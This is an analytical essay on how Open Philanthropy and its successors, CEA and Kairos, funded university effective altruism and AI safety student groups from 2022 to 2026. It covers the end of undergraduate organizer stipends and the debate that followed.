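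Barnes also thought the change would neglect work to improve the long-term future, as opposed to ensuring that there is one. If longtermism were false, an impartial person might do more good by helping animals or the poor, but people recruited to work on catastrophes might never switch. Barnes suspected that the motive was almost entirely public relations, which would make the change feel somewhat deceptive.

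Zabel replied that some of these drawbacks deserved a lot of weight, but that public relations was not her main reason. She had drafted her argument in summer 2022, and favoured the new term more now that she expected powerful AI sooner. Her *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022) supports her account of the timing. It listed work on recruiting for AI safety as a possible area for grants in March 2022, eight months before FTX collapsed. The wider discussion is harder to separate from FTX. Stern named the collapse as one of its causes, along with rapid AI progress and greater public acceptance of AI risk.

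Ian David Moss replied to Barnes's point about people alive today that, in rough calculations at the Effective Institutions Project, preventing catastrophes was hard to beat even over ten years. But he had not yet compared it with animal welfare, Barnes's main example. David Moss, who described Rethink Priorities' research on public attitudes, knew of no study that directly tested which message worked better. Private tests for various organizations had often produced surprising results.

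### Whether the money followed

By September 2023, Zabel's team had become Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, dropping "Effective Altruism" and "Longtermism" from its name. Its parent department also stopped calling itself "Longtermism". Barnes asked about this in Cotra, Hazell and colleagues' *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session. Ajeya Cotra, who led the work on technical AI safety, replied that nobody needed to be a longtermist to work on AI or biological risks. She said the new name did not reflect a sharp break in practice or imply a specific change of strategy. Her colleague Luke Muehlhauser added that "Global Catastrophic Risks" had been the department's original name.

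Stern's post is better evidence of a change in spending plans. The team expected to spend proportionally more on recruiting for particular longtermist causes and less on effective altruism, though it had not decided how much. This change was already under way before the working group met. Most members of the group also favoured a moderate shift, typically choosing 6 to 8 on a scale where 5 meant no change and 10 meant recruiting only for particular causes. Nearly all wanted to keep funding EA organizers. These were quick guesses from eight people, and readers complained that the group had nobody from an animal welfare organization.

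In the autumn 2023 job adverts, Open Philanthropy wrote that it wanted to try AI alignment groups at more universities and might look for people to found them. It also saw a gap in support for these groups, since CEA's accelerator generally served only EA groups and lacked a strong network in AI.

The grants to Arcadia Impact, which supports student groups in London, roughly show what happened next. The first two covered groups at Imperial College, King's College, University College and the London School of Economics.

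| Awarded | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $445,000 | EA groups at the four universities; a coworking space |
| November 2023 | $405,254 | EA and AI safety groups at the four universities; a coworking space |
| October 2024 | $1,635,580 | EA groups in London; an office; AI safety projects |

Open Philanthropy's description of the 2022 grant doesn't mention AI safety groups, but its page for the 2023 grant, *Arcadia Impact*, does. The 2024 grant, described in *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London*, also paid for two AI safety projects, London AI Safety Research Labs and Safe AI London. The London grants continued to fund EA groups as they added AI safety. The amounts don't show how much went to each, because every grant combined funding for groups with the cost of an office or coworking space.

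The two funders also describe the 2022 grant differently. Good Ventures' *London Effective Altruism Hub* lists it as part of work to grow "the EA community", while Open Philanthropy's page lists it as part of work to grow the community focused on global catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy probably updated its wording after the team changed its name, so anyone using these labels to measure the shift could mistake a change in wording for a change in spending.

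Support for AI safety groups grew in other ways. By October 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism had set up and spun out an organization to support them, according to its *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* (2024). Open Philanthropy recommended $886,285 to Kairos, which later took over funding most of the AI safety groups. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* dates the recommendation to the same month. Good Ventures says the money was for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship for such groups. In 2022, Bergal had listed residencies among the work that nobody was doing.

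The Kairos grant equaled about 15% of everything the fellowship had recommended to organizers by April 2024. Open Philanthropy also gave the Global Challenges Project $496,000 for student workshops on AI safety and biosecurity. These are substantial sums for AI safety, but Open Philanthropy also funded CEA, which supported EA groups. A fair comparison would have to include the part of CEA's money that went to those groups.

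The best evidence about the fellowship itself is a sentence in Rose's *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (2024). Apart from the money for EA groups, the "vast majority" of the programme's funding went to AI safety groups, the cause-specific kind that Nash had recommended. The groups on forecasting, rationality and other subjects that Bergal and Zabel had hoped to try therefore received little.

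Rose did not say how large the EA portion was. Suppose "vast majority" means 90% of the money that did not go to EA groups. If EA groups received 80% of the programme's money, AI safety groups received 18%. If EA groups received 30%, AI safety groups received 63%. Both cases fit Rose's statement. Without separate figures for each year, nobody outside the funder can tell how fast the shares changed.

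Even a rising share of funding for AI safety groups would not show that the evaluators had come to prefer them, because organizers chose what to apply for. In autumn 2023, the team was already receiving a large and growing number of applications for all kinds of AI safety recruitment and training. If more students wanted to start AI safety groups, those groups would have received more money even under the original rules.

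## The end of undergraduate pay and the handover of the groups

On 10 December 2024, Rose announced that Open Philanthropy would stop funding EA groups but continue funding AI safety groups. This looks like the next step in the shift Zabel had argued for, but the reasons Rose gave were mostly about who was best placed to run the programme. In the same post, Rose announced that Open Philanthropy would stop paying undergraduates, including those in AI safety groups.

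### What changed, and for whom

From January 2025, EA groups could no longer apply to Open Philanthropy for pay or expenses, and CEA took over their applications. Open Philanthropy would still fund food, posters, rooms and retreats for groups on AI safety and other subjects, and would still pay non-students to work with them full-time. New undergraduate applicants could no longer get a stipend, whatever their group was about. Those who had applied by the end of December 2024 kept the old terms, usually until the end of the academic year.

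The original post overlooked graduate students. Rose corrected it on 21 January 2025, saying that graduate organizers of non-EA groups could still get stipends because paying them was less unusual than paying undergraduates and they probably gave up more by organizing. In June 2025, Open Philanthropy was still offering them its late-2024 hourly rates. Graduate students who ran EA groups could not get any funding from the programme.

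### Why EA groups went to CEA

Rose wrote that the capacity-building team now funded more areas than in 2022 and often wanted to move its small-grant programmes elsewhere. Funding student groups well took an unusual amount of energy. CEA already mentored organizers and ran retreats for them, so it knew much more about how they were doing. Rose thought Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the programme but was not set up to be an excellent one.

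The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had stopped paying organizers in 2022 because its groups team was trying to do too much. By October 2024 it had a mentorship scheme that had reached 189 organizers in 34 countries that year, according to its *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*. The transfer put funding and advice for EA groups back in one organization.

Good Ventures had also said that it wanted to support fewer strategies and spend less energy on them. Rose described this as indirectly connected to the decision. Good Ventures had not made the decision, and student EA groups were not among the areas it was leaving, which included research on whether digital minds deserve moral concern.

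Rose also wrote that neither change reflected "any change in our thinking on the value of student groups", and that past data and newer evaluations suggested the groups did move graduates into jobs that do good. The post does not rank AI safety groups above EA groups. When the team gave up the AI safety groups too, seven months later, Open Philanthropy said there had previously been no clear candidate to take over their funding, which is enough to explain why the team kept them longer.

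The team's 2023 plan to favour recruiting for particular causes may still have made it easier to hand over the EA groups. But it did not stop supporting them altogether. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF, 2024)* records a grant of £240,000, about $323,000, from Open Philanthropy to CEA's groups team in September 2024, three months before the announcement.

### Why undergraduate pay ended

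Rose called the decision on stipends "tough and non-obvious". The team had surveyed organizers it funded and found that pay substantively raised their motivation, their hours and their own ratings of how effective they were, though the average effect was not enormous. Some could not have organized at all without the money. Organizers also reported that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they avoided mentioning the stipends for fear of this reaction. Organizers themselves had mixed attitudes to being paid.

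Rose gave no figures. The organizers surveyed had an interest in keeping the money, so their reports of bad reactions are more credible than their reports of benefits. But the reports of bad reactions were impressions, and some were about reactions the organizers feared but had not encountered. A survey of organizers also could not reach the students who mattered most, those who heard about the stipends and never came back.

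Rose also noted that student groups in other fields seldom paid undergraduates for part-time organizing. Rose referred to "weirdness points", the idea that people will tolerate only so much strangeness, so a group with unusual ideas should avoid seeming strange in other ways. Organizers already had to explain why they worried about AI or wanted to compare charities, and Rose thought it would be nice if they did not also have to defend their pay. Rose cited an earlier post by George Rosenfeld, who later joined Open Philanthropy, about how often first conversations about effective altruism had turned into arguments over its spending.

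Zabel's answer to such worries in 2022 had been to explain unusual choices openly. In her post with Bergal, she judged that this had worked fairly well so far, especially with the people whose opinions mattered most to the team's goals. But explaining such choices is harder for an undergraduate at a clubs fair than for a funder writing a long post for readers who already know its work.

The team kept part of Zabel's approach. It still paid for retreats, meals and sometimes offices, which are also unusual at some universities, because Rose thought their benefits were larger relative to their costs. The experiment with higher pay had lasted about two and a half years.

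Her expectation that pay would look more natural in AI safety groups is harder to assess, because Rose ended undergraduate stipends in both kinds of group and did not say whether the surveys had found any difference between the two. Students may be more likely to compare an AI safety group with the debating society, whose organizers are unpaid, than with a technology company.

### The argument over appearances

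In the replies to Rose, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong, objected that Open Philanthropy was making less cost-effective grants in order to look frugal. If unpaid organizers achieve less, the funder has to spend more elsewhere to do the same amount of good.

Habryka also thought organizers would now have more to explain. Before, they could say they were paid because it was cost-effective. Now they would have to say that the group's own principles favoured paying them, but that the funder had given way because people found it strange. He expected this to lose the movement more respect in the long run, since people admire those who stick to their principles.

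Zach Stein-Perlman replied that this was circular. Open Philanthropy's principle is to do whatever it believes has the best overall results, including the effects on its reputation. If it believed ending stipends would have better results, it was following that principle. It might have misjudged how much appearances matter, but that would be an ordinary mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that pay lets an organizer recruit 30% more students but hurts the group's reputation enough that a fifth of those who would have joined stay away. The group ends up with 4% more members than it would have with a volunteer (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). If a quarter stay away, it ends up slightly smaller. A moderate dislike of stipends can therefore cancel most or all of a substantial benefit, which may be why the team found the decision hard.

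Habryka answered that Stein-Perlman's reasoning would also justify misdescribing the principles of effective altruism whenever this led listeners to act better. He objected that the decision relied on the ignorance of the students the group existed to teach, and he saw at least a hint of deception in raising the true cost of the work to make it look cheaper. He did not claim that appearances should be ignored.

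The charge of deception seems weak, because Rose published the reasons. An organizer can truthfully say that most student societies use volunteers and that the funder would rather pay for events. Habryka's doubt about the forecast is a stronger objection, since neither he nor Rose had evidence about the long-run effect on the movement's reputation.

A commenter called David T questioned whether the stipends had ever been cost-effective, since paid organizers may do more work than volunteers but not enough more to justify the expense. And if an organizer's main job is to persuade people to be more altruistic, being paid unusually well for something other students do for free could make that harder.

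At late-2024 rates, a US undergraduate who organized for 15 hours a week over a 30-week year would have received roughly $9,500 to $12,000. In June 2025, groups commonly asked Open Philanthropy for $2,000 to $10,000 a year to cover all their expenses. One stipend could therefore have covered a typical group's other expenses for the year.

Habryka agreed that he was inferring the stipends' value. He said Open Philanthropy staff had told him that funding university groups was substantially better than most of their other grants. But that would be a claim about the groups as a whole, and a group can be an excellent use of money even if the stipend adds little to what a volunteer would have done.

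### Students who need the money

Another commenter, Jason, wanted an exception for organizers in financial need, with pay capped at what students at the same university usually earn. Evidence of need could include receiving need-based financial aid or giving up a paid campus job to organize. Running a group helps people get jobs in a competitive field, and Jason thought making it unpaid would favour students whose families could support them, whether or not they were the best candidates.

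Organizers raised the same worry in comments on a companion post by the Centre for Effective Altruism. One of them, Weronika, said an Open Philanthropy grant was the most important thing that let her start a group, which she ran alone. Without it, she would probably have had to take a job, which she did not think she could combine with studying and organizing. A second commenter guessed that few of the applicants who asked for stipends did so mainly because of money troubles. A third cited a survey in which 56% of full-time UK undergraduates had paid jobs, working an average of 14.5 hours a week.

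The busier part-time organizers spent about that much time on their groups, so for many students organizing would have to replace a job. A test of financial need might miss some of them. Weronika said that she was not in financial difficulty and had no unusual living costs, fees or loans, so Jason's exception might have excluded her. Lower stipends for everyone, which David T also suggested, would have covered more such cases and looked less extravagant. Rose does not say in the post whether the team considered either option.

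CEA promised to look into pay for part-time organizers and hoped to publish something by summer 2025. It considered the concern that unpaid organizing would make groups less diverse, but it shared some of Open Philanthropy's worries and lacked the staff to run a stipend programme at the time.

### The handover to Kairos

On 22 July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed what remained of its university programme and passed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, a non-profit that had started in mid-2024. Open Philanthropy wrote that Kairos had a strong team and a substantive record of supporting organizers, and that organizers had benefited from more active help than a grantmaker could give. Open Philanthropy's own 2024 grant to Kairos had funded some of that earlier work. Open Philanthropy repeated that its view of student groups had not changed.

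Kairos combined the funding with its existing mentorship scheme to create the Pathfinder Fellowship. At the launch, Kairos said it would fund groups at levels similar to Open Philanthropy's and set a similar bar for admission, using slightly different criteria. Each new group would first get $500, then more based on a budget its organizers drew up with a mentor. Kairos planned to give most groups a card with a spending limit instead of paying individuals a lump sum. It would do this through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that handles money for other projects. Students would no longer have to take group funds into their own bank accounts or deal with the tax.

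The handover left a gap for groups on subjects other than effective altruism and AI safety. After the 2024 announcement, Saul Munn asked what would happen to university clubs for forecasting, biosecurity and rationality. Open Philanthropy was still inviting forecasting and biosecurity groups to apply in June 2025. Pathfinder accepts only groups on AI safety or AI policy, and Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* page lists successors only for those and for EA groups. Organizations with full-time staff can still apply to Coefficient Giving directly, but a student forecasting club is unlikely to have any.

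### What groups can get now

By late 2026, neither successor was paying undergraduates.

| | CEA, for EA groups | Kairos, for AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Group expenses | By default, $400–9,000 a year depending on size | $500 to start, then an agreed budget |
| Undergraduate pay | No | No |
| Graduate student pay | No | Some may receive a stipend |
| Mentorship | At least three meetings a semester | Regular calls with an experienced organizer |

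According to its *Group Support Grants* page, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) pays for books, snacks, venues and advertising, and sometimes for retreats. It sets detailed limits, such as $6 a person for snacks at an event and normally only one or two meals a semester, whereas Open Philanthropy had let groups spend more freely. One organizer in each group must pass an interview of 20 to 25 minutes about effective altruism and how to run a group, and about three quarters of active lead organizers pass. CEA does not fund AI safety groups, though an EA group can use its grant for an AI safety course.

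The Organizer Support Program (OSP), the Centre for Effective Altruism's mentorship scheme, includes more than 600 organizers in 43 countries, some of whom run city and national groups. It offers no stipend, but the Centre asks applicants to get in touch if this affects their ability to take part.

CEA also gives closer support to EA groups at ten leading universities, including the four whose groups scored highest in the 2020 survey. By 2027, it wants each of these groups to produce at least eight highly engaged members a year who take significant action on the movement's principles. In February 2026, CEA reported that it had revived several of the groups, including Stanford's, which once had a large influence on the field. The Stanford group's apparent decline shows how much these groups depend on a few students who soon graduate.

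Pathfinder has fewer organizers but has grown fast. In autumn 2025, Kairos had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. By September 2026, it was supporting more than 100 organizers a semester, up from 15 in its early days. Experienced organizers who no longer need a mentor can apply for money alone through Kairos' *Pathfinder Support Grants*, normally after completing the fellowship. The terms on pay have stayed the same. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026), a notice for the round that closed in July, lists stipends only for graduate students.

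### Kairos's $50 million

In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million for the next two years, all from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Besides supporting student groups, Kairos runs a large research training programme and career workshops, and plans an incubator for new organizations. In a September job advert, *Head of Groups*, Kairos put the funding for AI safety groups at $9.5 million over two years and the number of groups at nearly 100.

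That is about 60% more than Open Philanthropy recommended to members of its whole fellowship, including EA groups, between 2022 and April 2024. Split evenly among 100 groups, it would give each $47,500 a year, but Kairos also wants to start new groups, run residencies for organizers and hire full-time staff who each look after several groups in a region. There is still money for organizing, though more of it may go to professionals, including the head of groups, who will earn at least $140,000 a year.

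Undergraduates still have little time to organize groups. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, looks for students to start groups. By its count, only 37 of the top 100 US universities have one. It says the two main things that deter students from starting groups are the time that organizing takes and the fear of becoming the AI safety person on campus. It proposes having its own team or volunteers from other groups do some of the early work.

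Kairos has become more enthusiastic about students partly because it thinks they start useful work sooner than it used to expect. It once estimated that the best people in its programmes took one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. This covers only those it considers most promising, and Kairos is only two years old, so it cannot yet have seen many people who take longer. It attributes most of the change to a greater sense of urgency about AI, which has led some people to drop out of university, a drawback the estimate does not reflect.

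It has also identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after joining one of its programmes. This figure is also weak evidence about student groups, because it includes people from the research programme, which has many more participants than Pathfinder.

Some readers of the Kairos announcement worried that Kairos was taking on too many new projects at once. Another asked whether more safety researchers might let AI companies move faster. An organizer of an AI safety group replied that safety is the more neglected field, so training one safety researcher would probably be worth it even if Kairos inadvertently trained one capabilities researcher too. If there were nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, adding one of each would increase the number of safety researchers by nine times as large a percentage. But the reader was worried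 that companies might use the safety work itself to speed up, which could happen whatever the ratio.

Coefficient Giving therefore still pays for most AI safety groups, through Kairos. It also still has some influence over how they develop, since Kairos thanked Bergal and the capacity-building team for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. Kairos now chooses and supports the groups. It says it provides most of the support they get, so a group it turns down has few other places to apply.

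EA groups are in a similar position with CEA, which paused its grants to groups in mid-2025 and resumed payments that August. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which had funded student groups separately before 2022, became part of CEA in July 2025.
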